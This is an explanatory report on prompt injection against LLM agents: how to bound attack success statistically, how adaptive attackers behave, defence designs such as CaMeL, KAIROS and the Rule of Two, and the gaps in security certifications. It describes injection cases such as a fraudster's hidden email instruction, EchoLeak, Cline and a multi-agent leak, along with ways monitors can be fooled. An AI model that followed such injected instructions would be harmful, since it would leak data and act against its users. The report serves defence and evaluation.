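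Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts when writing code but usually failed within 200 when operating a computer through a graphical interface. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the latter failure rate to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly misjudge the security of an assistant that clicks through web pages. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the public competition and 4.7% in Gray Swan's benchmark. Much of that gap probably arises because the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong, while anyone could enter the competition.

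### What 300 failed attacks prove

If a tester attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one success would exceed 95%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. After *n* attempts with no successes, this bound is approximately 3/*n*.

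If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same calculation as for the rigged emails earlier. To promise that 100 attempts together have at most a 1% chance of success, a vendor needs a rate of about 0.01% per attempt. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test attacks without any successes. In general, to show with the same confidence that an attacker with *k* attempts has a total chance of success below *q*, the tester needs roughly 3*k*/*q* attacks, all of which fail.

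Published tests are much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such scenarios, however many attempts the testers made in each. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, each pair of models met five times per scenario. When the attacker lost all five, the 95% interval for its success rate still reached 43%.

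The formula for repeated attempts also depends on their being independent, and the published figures show that they are not.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries*, all models | 0.3% | 15 | 4.7% | 11.4% |

In the first two rows, the attackers did worse than predicted, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Attackers succeed on the easy tasks early, so the later attempts all go into the hard ones. In an extreme case, if an assistant always failed on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, the attackers' success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. In the third row, the attackers did better than predicted, at least partly because they learned from their failures (though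 the 0.3% is based on only three successes). Testers therefore can't calculate the risk from 100 attempts by measuring the risk from one, and have to let the attacker make all 100.

### Attackers do not draw a random sample

A larger test gives a tighter bound on how often attacks succeed, but only for attacks like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the tested attacks as a random sample of all attacks, much as an opinion poll treats its respondents as a random sample of voters. Real attackers, however, look for attacks the tester missed and reuse any that work.

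To test how reliably known attacks work, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, unchanged, three times each against the same model. The replays succeeded 67% of the time. So a model that almost never fails on the first attempt can fail two times in three when the attacker already has the right text. The sequences worked only 12% of the time against the other two models. But some attacks transfer more widely. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

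*26th June 2026*, by the software developer Willison (2026), discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below 0.05%, but the same objection applies. Willison points out that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and he still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

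Damianakis and Psounis group all injection techniques into classes and define *R*(*c*) as the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attack from class *c*. An attacker can choose any class, so the system is only as robust as its lowest *R*(*c*). A tester who tries only some of the classes finds the lowest value among those, which can be higher than the true minimum but never lower, so leaving out classes can make the system look safer than it is.

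Adaptive attacks don't necessarily solve this, because they tend to reuse whatever worked before. Google's adaptive attacker failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when Google restricted it to a single type of technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently hadn't explored it fully.

Damianakis and Psounis found a similar trade-off in their attack program, AutoPI, which they ran against the model Qwen3.6-35B with up to 529 attempts per scenario. When AutoPI refined one strong attack, it broke 67% of scenarios but used only 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. When it worked through the catalogue instead, it broke 43% of scenarios but did so with 31 techniques, which gives the developer a longer list of weaknesses to repair.

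### What testing is good for

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". I think that is right, but a failed attempt by a capable attacker is still useful. Testing can also show whether systems are improving. Given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Schneier, a security expert, considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but he takes such results as evidence that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

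Some of this progress survives adaptive attacks. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and three other attack programs against Claude Haiku 5.5. None succeeded in more than 6 of the 97 scenarios, while AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded in 4. Adaptation therefore added very little here, although it had been very effective against the 12 defences. All four attackers were programs, and people might have done better.

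Rankings can be misleading because a system can be strong in one task and weak in another. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, with 60 contests per model and scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the previous user's password in 38 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. When the attacker invented better review scores for a rejected paper, Gemini accepted the paper in 47 contests and Opus in none. On this evidence, Opus is the better choice for a conference organiser, but Gemini is the better choice for a company whose assistant handles passwords, even though Opus has the better average.

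Finding such a weakness is useful because someone can then try to repair it. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across all three models, the false review scores had worked in 13 of 45 contests before the change and worked in none after it. The password still leaked in 18 of 45 contests, the same number as before. The combined success rate over six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%, but that figure alone would not have shown that the added paragraph stopped one attack and did nothing against the other.

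Testing and repair can also make attacks require more attempts, but each attempt takes little computation. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* typically needed 13 attempts to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 to break GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON, counting only successful attacks. AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt on Qwen, and at that rate 110 attempts take about a minute. On a live system, each failed attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker, so a defence that only increases the number of attempts is much less useful if the operator doesn't monitor failures.

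### What a test report has to state

The experiments above show how much a result depends on details that a single percentage leaves out. To make two reports comparable, testers need to state at least the following.

- The threat model, including what the attacker saw after each attempt. Knowing about MELON raised the success rate from 76% to 95%.
- How many attempts the attacker had, whether they could learn from failures, and whether the rate is per attempt, per submission or per task.
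- Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards and for what kind of work.
- What counted as success. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes under their main criterion and 152 under a broader one that included secrets quoted in a refusal. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers who only wanted to influence Sonnet 5's answer succeeded in 41% of tasks, against 8% when they wanted it to change something in an application.
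- Who or what carried out the attacks, and which types of technique they used. Results for each type should appear separately, as they do in tests of biometric systems.
- How many trials the result rests on, and the range of true rates compatible with it.
- How much ordinary work the system still completed.

Developers' reports from spring 2026 fell well short of this. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use and showed for most of them how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks on one kind of use. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3, though its report on Gemini 4 does state the number of attempts. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

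## Can the software around the model contain a successful attack?

Testing measures how often attacks on a model succeed. Another approach is to assume that some will succeed and use ordinary software to limit the damage. SC Media compares this to a change in corporate security about a decade ago, when companies stopped trying to block all malware and began limiting how far an infection could spread.

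The basic limit is **least privilege**, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The insurer's assistant described earlier can open any customer's file, but it needs only those of today's claimants. If the database blocks every other request, the fraudster can't use the email to reach other customers' files, whatever the model does.

An agent can call a tool by name and let a separate program add the password, so the agent never sees it. SC Media warns that the password can still leak if the agent writes the rest of the request, because a manipulated agent can address the request to the attacker's server. A safer tool writes the request itself and lets the agent fill in only a few fixed fields.

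A **sandbox** is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox is little help when the agent needs both a secret and an internet connection for its work, because the agent can send the secret over the connection. For such cases, an operator can require a person to approve risky actions. Google's principles for agents, which Willison quotes, call for explicit human confirmation before an agent deletes large amounts of data, authorises a significant payment or changes security settings.

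### At most two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these measures into a rule of thumb. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule has a precedent in the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that the project's programmers have had a guideline since 2019 to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

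The insurer's assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so the insurer would have to give one up.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the insurer loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy input | Reads only emails from known senders, such as its own loss adjusters | Summaries of claims from the public |
| Sensitive access | Cannot open customers' files | Checking a claim against the policy |
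| Outside action | Sends an email only after a handler approves it | Automatic replies |

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. It might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets that access.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available. But he soon objected, in a forum post as simonw, that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even if it has no access to anything sensitive.

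The attack on Cline supports his argument. Cline's agent nominally had only untrustworthy input and the ability to run commands, but the attacker reached the publishing credentials through the shared cache. EchoLeak used a different pair, untrustworthy input and access to sensitive data, and sent the data out through an image in Copilot's answer.

A defender of the rule could reply that the cache was a sensitive system and that loading a picture is outside communication, so all three properties were present. That defense preserves the rule but makes it harder to use, because an operator must find every side effect of the surrounding software to count the properties correctly. The count can also change. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) cautions that attackers often find ways to manipulate input that an operator once considered trusted. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

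### CaMeL, step by step

The rule of two treats the agent as a single unit. An operator can also split the agent, so that the part that reads a stranger's text is not the part that decides what to do. Willison proposed such a "dual LLM" design in 2023. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed it into CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. Applied to the insurer, with a handler who asks for a summary of the new claims, it goes like this:

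1. **The plan.** A first model, the planner, sees the handler's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the new claims, has each one summarised and shows the results.
2. **The reading.** The program passes each email to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value, such as a summary or a date.
3. **The labels.** The interpreter, a conventional piece of software that runs the program, attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
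4. **The policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The fraudster's hidden sentence is an instruction to send another customer's file to an outside address. The program has no step that opens a customer's file or sends an email, and the planner never receives the sentence. If the interpreter works correctly, this leak is impossible, however persuasive the sentence is.

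Suppose the handler also asks the assistant to send each claimant a copy of their policy. The program now has to open files and send emails. The fraudster can't add a step, but he can put another customer's policy number in his claim, and the program will fetch the wrong file. The labels let the system enforce a rule that a customer's file can go only to the address on record for that customer, which would block the email.

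Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, counted how often each protection is needed across the 144 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that would never appear in the plan, so separating the planner from the reader is generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, so stopping the attack depends on labels and policies.

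### What the fraudster can still do

The second model writes its summary from the fraudster's email, so a hidden sentence can still make it report that a loss adjuster has inspected the kitchen and approved the payment. The handler reads this and pays. The policy check doesn't prevent this because no tool did anything forbidden. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the problems its rule doesn't prevent.

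Claimants could always lie to an insurer, but a handler who would doubt a claimant's word may believe the same statement when it appears to be the assistant's own finding. The insurer can reduce the danger by having each email summarised separately, so that one claimant can't distort another's summary. It can also limit the second model to fixed fields, such as the date, the amount and a type of damage from a list. Red Hat describes a design of this kind, in which agents without privileges convert risky text into approved data types before a privileged agent acts on it. Blocking free text also removes useful context, so the agents sometimes do their jobs less well.

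CaMeL also can't help much when the user tells the assistant to follow a document's instructions. One AgentDojo task is to make the payment described in a file, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues note that this attack succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, and that Debenedetti and colleagues consider it outside their threat model. The attack also succeeded against Garby and colleagues' own agent, in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Software that tracks where data came from can block every payment based on the file or allow them all, but it can't tell an honest invoice from a false one. The insurer would face the same problem if a handler told the assistant to "do whatever the claimants ask".

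In another task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner produced a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. Garby and colleagues had switched off the policy checks for that run.

### The price in completed tasks

Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. In the table, attack success is per attacked task. The first three rows come from *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) and the fourth from *SecureClaw* (2026).

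| Model | Attack success, without → with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 26.5% |
| *SecureClaw* rerun | with CaMeL: 0 of 629 | with CaMeL: 29 of 97 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but with the two more capable models in Hempel and colleagues' test, it also prevented more than half of the work the agent could otherwise do. It also costs more to run, using about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent, according to its developers.

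Some of the loss in task completion comes from the policies. In Garby and colleagues' banking test with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of how a policy can block an ordinary task. A plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends him a note about a meeting. One of their sample policies forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. This would stop an attacker who plants a false address for Bob, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's address comes from the messages either way.

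The rest of the loss occurs because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output's format, so experimenters have to add this information, and results probably depend on how well they do it. Planning is even harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan must allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

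Open-ended tasks, where each step depends on the result of the last one, are also difficult for other designs. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on such tasks with GPT-4o. With Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, the agent completed 6.7% of the tasks when there was no attack, against 53.3% without a defence. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did not reduce the number of tasks completed, but attacks still succeeded 27.6% of the time with spotlighting and 31.2% with prompt sandwiching, against 37.8% without a defence. Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with these figures but left out CaMeL because it fixes its plan before the task begins.

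More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on multi-step professional tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL's benefit is also harder to see with stronger models. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded even without CaMeL, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time. An operator might therefore doubt that CaMeL is worth losing 13 points of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model tested on a large scale.

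### Deciding later

A policy that must allow or block every action immediately will block a lot of legitimate work. KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, can also postpone the decision. It runs outside the agent and intercepts every file change and network request. A written policy allows most of these immediately. KAIROS holds the rest while the agent continues, as far as possible, with a temporary copy. Before anything becomes irreversible, a second model or a person reviews what has happened since and decides whether to allow the held action.

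In one example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the internet. One step in the guide is to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects do this, so the policy can't classify the script as harmful or safe. KAIROS holds the script back while the agent carries on. When the script runs, it tries to send out a secret key. The policy blocks that request, and the second model discards the script because of the attempt.

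On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When Hempel and colleagues had the system refuse everything the policy didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. However, the flexible version's second model also reads text from strangers and can be fooled. On a different benchmark, 8.8% of attacks optimised against KAIROS succeeded. Many of the decisions that make KAIROS useful therefore still depend on a model's behaviour, which an operator can only measure.

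### Why an assessor might prefer rules in code

An assessor can check a requirement such as "a customer's file may go only to that customer's address on record" by reading the function that enforces it and trying it on a few addresses. The function will give the same answer each time, so a second assessor should reach the same verdict. The rule still applies after the insurer replaces the model, and an attacker gains little by knowing it. By contrast, in the previous section's example, it took about 30,000 failed attacks to support a modest claim about a model's behaviour, and assessors would have to repeat those tests for the next model.

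Assessors can also automate part of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each CaMeL plan into a diagram of its possible steps and check it against the policies before any tool runs. If a plan could break a policy, the checker shows the steps that would lead to the violation. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Garby and colleagues built an agent in their own small programming language, with computer-checked proofs that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions. A plan can make an exception only with an explicit "endorse" command, so a reviewer can search for every place where the guarantee is relaxed.

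Code that is open to review can still be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an instruction that depends on a secret actually changes it. A variable that stays the same can also reveal something about the secret, but CaMeL does not label it. They also found that CaMeL's software retries a blocked plan without tracking the information the block reveals, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time.

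Rules about tools cover only actions taken through those tools. If an agent can write and run its own script, the script may reach a file or a website without triggering any policy function. Hempel and colleagues placed their monitor outside the agent for this reason. Their guarantee that nothing leaves without passing the monitor holds for any model, but it assumes that no other way out exists and that the monitor has no flaws, so an assessor has to check both assumptions.

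Checking each part separately isn't enough either. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent read the database and the second had the result summarised, and the instruction changed neither agent's plan. But the second agent pasted the summary into its request to the third, whose planner treated the entire request as coming from a trusted user and added a step to email the outsider. An assessor checking each agent separately could have correctly approved all three and still missed the flaw in how they were connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by having the agents send each other instructions and data separately, after which none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

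### Policies and approvers

Somebody has to write the policies, which the benchmark studies mostly avoided doing. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with none, because any selection would have been arbitrary and would have determined the results. An insurer has to choose. The rule about the address on record needs exceptions for customers who move house, hire a lawyer or ask for the file to go to a broker. Each exception makes the assistant more useful but also gives a fraudster something to imitate. Hempel and colleagues think an operator can rarely write down in advance everything a user might legitimately want.

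The usual answer is to have a person approve whatever the policy doesn't settle, but Meta admits that users may confirm a warning blindly. In the KAIROS figures, when there was no attack, the policy released 83% of the agent's actions by itself and referred the rest to the second model. That model approved all but one, and the one refusal was a mistake, so a person in its place could have approved every action without error. After some weeks of approving harmless actions, a claims handler is unlikely to check the address on the one email that matters. Approval probably works better for rare actions, such as a large payment, than for every message.

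### Adoption by late 2026

Products had adopted very little of this by the middle of 2026. A specialist at Sophos, writing in SC Media after April, found no production-ready implementation of CaMeL. None of the widely used agent programs named in the article, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, used CaMeL or the dual LLM design. Most offered some form of sandbox, but users often had to switch it on. Sophos sells security products, and the article recommends measures that companies can take without waiting for such designs.

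Red Hat gave a similar account in late August, still describing damage containment as a promising approach from the research community. It explained that a design that separates privileges has to fit a particular application, so a supplier can't easily build it into a general platform. Developers have adopted narrower restrictions, such as the limit on opening web addresses that OpenAI introduced after ShadowLeak.

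The slow uptake may be due as much to what vendors sell as to engineering. In a 2025 paper that Willison quotes, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe design patterns that protect agents by preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks", but vendors usually advertise general-purpose assistants as able to do almost anything. An insurer that wants only claim summaries and a few standard replies could accept such limits much more easily.

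## What do existing security certificates check?

An insurer choosing a claims assistant can rarely inspect the supplier's software, so it asks for documents such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a Common Criteria certificate or a US federal authorisation. Each involves an outside assessor and can take months to get, but a supplier can obtain any of these without anyone sending its model a manipulated input.

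| Document | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Main evidence | Manipulated inputs sent to the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How a company manages information security | Certification body | Policies, records, interviews | Not required |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls | Accounting firm | Samples of records | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI work | Certification body | Risk assessments, records, interviews | Not required |
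| Common Criteria certificate | One version of one product in one configuration | Laboratory, with a national scheme reviewing its work | Product documents, tests, attempted attacks | Only if the model is inside the evaluated part and the tests cover it |
| FedRAMP authorisation | One cloud service | Independent assessor, then a federal agency | Tests of controls, scans, a penetration test | Possible, but the underlying control doesn't ask for it |

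### Audits of the company

To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, a company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to reduce them. It lists the controls in a "statement of applicability" and gives reasons for leaving any out. An auditor then reads the policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it says. The standard doesn't mention prompt injection, though an alert auditor may ask why a company didn't list it as a risk.

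A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, although sales staff often call it a certification. The accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the accountant might pick 25 new employees and check that a manager approved each one's access. A Type 2 report lists every test and its result, so the insurer can check whether any test involved the model.

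*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) describes standards such as ISO 27001 as high-level overviews and warns that somebody must still check in detail how each control works. For a filter in front of a language model, this would mean attacking the filter, because an auditor who only confirms that it exists and that someone reviews its settings every quarter does not know whether it stops anything.

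### What an AI management certificate leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It sets requirements for a company's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to run its AI work. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici write in *CEDAR-42001* (2026) that the standard doesn't certify the safety or security of a deployed system. They study AI that controls machinery, such as robots and driverless cars, but the point applies equally to an AI office assistant.

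To find out how much a verdict of "conforms" leaves out, Surve and colleagues broke the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions and invented a company, Meridian Robotics, whose policies and records sometimes contradicted each other. For each question, an assessor first determined whether Meridian conformed, then scored the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects. Three of these were whether anyone monitored the practice, whether Meridian improved it, and whether it was coordinated across the parts of the system. If those three scores averaged at least 2.5, the practice counted as "high assurance".

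| Result | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Conforms, high assurance | 49 |
| Conforms, medium or low assurance | 94 |
| Conforms, with an opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor nonconformity | 8 |
| Major nonconformity | 7 |

A manager who saw only the conformity findings would read that 143 of 159 answers, or 90%, were fine. The extra scores showed that only 49 of those 143 had strong evidence behind them. They also showed specific weaknesses, such as an average of 0.8 out of 4 for monitoring in practices concerning the robots' perception. Meridian had also left its fleet's communication network out of the management system, although the network carried the robots' stop commands.

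The figures describe a fictional company, so we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are. The researchers also chose the threshold for "high", and under four alternatives the share of conforming answers that counted as high ranged from 22% to 46%. A low score means there is little evidence for a practice, not that the practice has failed.

Even a perfect score on the audit would not show that the robots resist manipulated inputs. Surve and colleagues say that their method doesn't evaluate adversarial robustness and that technical tests need evidence from outside the audit. They assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance and only 32 to some part of the machine.

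### Federal authorisation and the unfinished AI overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and the FedRAMP programme applies it to cloud services. An independent assessor tests the controls, scans for known software flaws and runs a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An authorisation is therefore one organisation's decision about its own risk, and the insurer might reasonably decide otherwise.

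The SP 800-53 control for penetration testing doesn't require testers to attack a model, and it lets the organisation choose which systems to test and how often. An organisation can therefore meet the control without trying a manipulated email on its AI system, even though a penetration test is the obvious place to do so.

NIST is working on **overlays** that adapt the catalogue to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. Five are planned, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST doesn't require anyone to use them. It first expected to publish a draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. An annotated outline by NIST (2026) moved the first draft to the quarter ending in June 2026 and the final versions to 2027. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page,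 *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a concept paper and that outline. The project had been renamed because an executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applications. It links controls to the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so an assessor would at least have to consider evasion. Of the 11 controls it discusses in detail, only five belong to the "moderate" set that NIST assumes an organisation already has. An organisation with only the moderate set may therefore have none of the other six, which include threat modelling, preventing data leaks and detecting unauthorised commands.

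Two passages show how hard the rest will be to write. One recommends testing a model against benchmarks of known attack types and deploying it only if it meets "organization-defined quality metrics". The organisation therefore sets its own standard for acceptance, and a model that does well on known attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts. The other passage suggests checking inputs for system commands, much as SQL injection attacks are identified. This might work for a model that reads sensor values, but for an assistant that reads free text it faces David C's objection that an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

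### How Common Criteria examines a product

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the only one of the five schemes designed to certify an individual product. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes it from the viewpoint of a former evaluator of network and server products. More than 30 countries recognise its certificates. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The vendor first writes a **security target**, a document that states what the vendor claims the product does. It also defines the **target of evaluation**, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", which the vendor may assume is secure. The laboratory sets up the product according to the vendor's instructions, runs the tests and records the evidence for each verdict. A national body reviews the work and issues the certificate.

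A certificate's usefulness depends on where the vendor draws the boundary of what is examined. Patel notes that a certified product's most-used features may never have been examined if they fall outside that boundary. A vendor of claims assistants could include the login page, the encryption and the logs, but treat the language model as an outside service. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover the language model, which is the part the fraudster attacks.

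Some schemes give vendors less freedom. In the US, a product must exactly match a **protection profile**, a standard set of requirements for its category. The vendor can't drop awkward requirements or add new ones, so if the profile omits manipulated inputs, the certificate won't cover them either.

### Attack potential

The laboratory also has to look for vulnerabilities. In evaluations based on protection profiles, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses that might apply to the product, then test whether they can exploit them. They consider only attackers up to a stated **attack potential**, a rating of what an attack requires, including time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to the product. The profiles usually specify "basic" attack potential, which Patel explains as limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

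The difficulty is that a tester can follow a procedure for checking a claim but not for discovering an unknown flaw. How deep the search goes depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers once defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. At the other end of the scale, a cryptographic weakness called ROCA turned up in chips certified as resistant to attackers with high potential. (Patel worked at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and has less hands-on experience of vulnerability analysis than of the other stages.)

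Prompt injection fits awkwardly into this rating. The fraudster's email takes perhaps ten minutes to write and needs no special equipment or inside knowledge, so it is well within basic attack potential. Public sources also contain many examples. If the model were inside the boundary, a conscientious evaluator would have to try injections, and the results described earlier suggest that we should expect one to succeed eventually. The vendor would then have to restrict what the assistant can do, narrow its claims or move the model outside the boundary. Moving the model is probably the cheapest option, but it produces the least informative certificate.

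### When the product changes

A Common Criteria certificate covers only one exact version of a product in one exact configuration. Schemes can extend a certificate to small updates through a process called assurance continuity, but a major change needs a new evaluation. Assurance continuity is much slower than attackers, so when a vendor releases an urgent patch, customers have to choose between running an uncertified version and keeping a known flaw.

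Configurations also change after certification. For example, an administrator may switch on an old setting to help one customer and forget to switch it off, while the certificate stays the same. Patel suggests giving products a command that reports whether they are still in the certified configuration.

The insurer may not have this choice. If its assistant relies on a model that another company hosts, that company can replace the model overnight. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) pointed out that robustness results hold only for a certain version of a model. They suggested repeating the evaluation at regular checkpoints, at a potentially high cost. Jain and colleagues found that attacks often don't carry over from one model to another, so a new model might resist every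 attack in the old test report but be vulnerable to different ones.

### Where a learned model fits badly

A Common Criteria evaluator compares a product with a description of what it should do. In one of Patel's examples, a security target lists twelve encryption options, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds only nine, so the claim is false. Nobody can write such a list for a requirement like "summarises claims correctly". Berghoff and colleagues observe that developers usually can't be entirely sure that a neural network works correctly, even when nobody is attacking it.

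Without a full description of how a system should behave, it's hard to tell a flaw from a normal error. A router that accepts a forged digital certificate even once has a flaw, but a claims assistant that misreads one email in 200 may be as accurate as its supplier promised. If a claimant worded one of those emails to cause the misreading, the output can look the same as it would after an ordinary error.

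An evaluator also needs to know why a system responded correctly. In Common Criteria testing, a device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error hasn't passed. If an assistant ignores an instruction planted in an email, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it treated the instruction as data, recognised a familiar attack or happened to pick different words that time. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that recognising familiar attacks explains much of assistants' resistance. If so, an unfamiliar attack may still work.

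Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' manual, includes a section on "flaw remediation", the developer's procedures for dealing with flaws in the product. Even with excellent procedures, a company can keep finding flaws of the same kind. In ordinary software, a good repair can remove a whole class of attacks, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection, but OpenAI's first repair of ShadowLeak blocked only one way of getting data out.

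Vendors may also have to vouch for components they didn't make. Patel found that vendors make their most exact claims about encryption, although they often buy the encryption library and the chip from others. The chip's supplier may refuse to document how the chip generates random numbers, which stalls the evaluation. A company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model has the same problem, because it didn't train the model and can't inspect it.

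None of this rules out a Common Criteria evaluation of AI, and people are working on one. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a presentation by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists what the EU's version of the scheme would need, including new protection profiles, extra requirements specific to AI and standards for evaluating machine learning. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) announced a conference talk on 1 October proposing a modular profile for machine-learning systems. Its presenters want evaluators to apply familiar vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to AI-specific assets rather than concentrate on exploiting the model. That would make the work easier to standardise, but it could leave the model's response to a rigged email largely untested, depending on how they define the assets.

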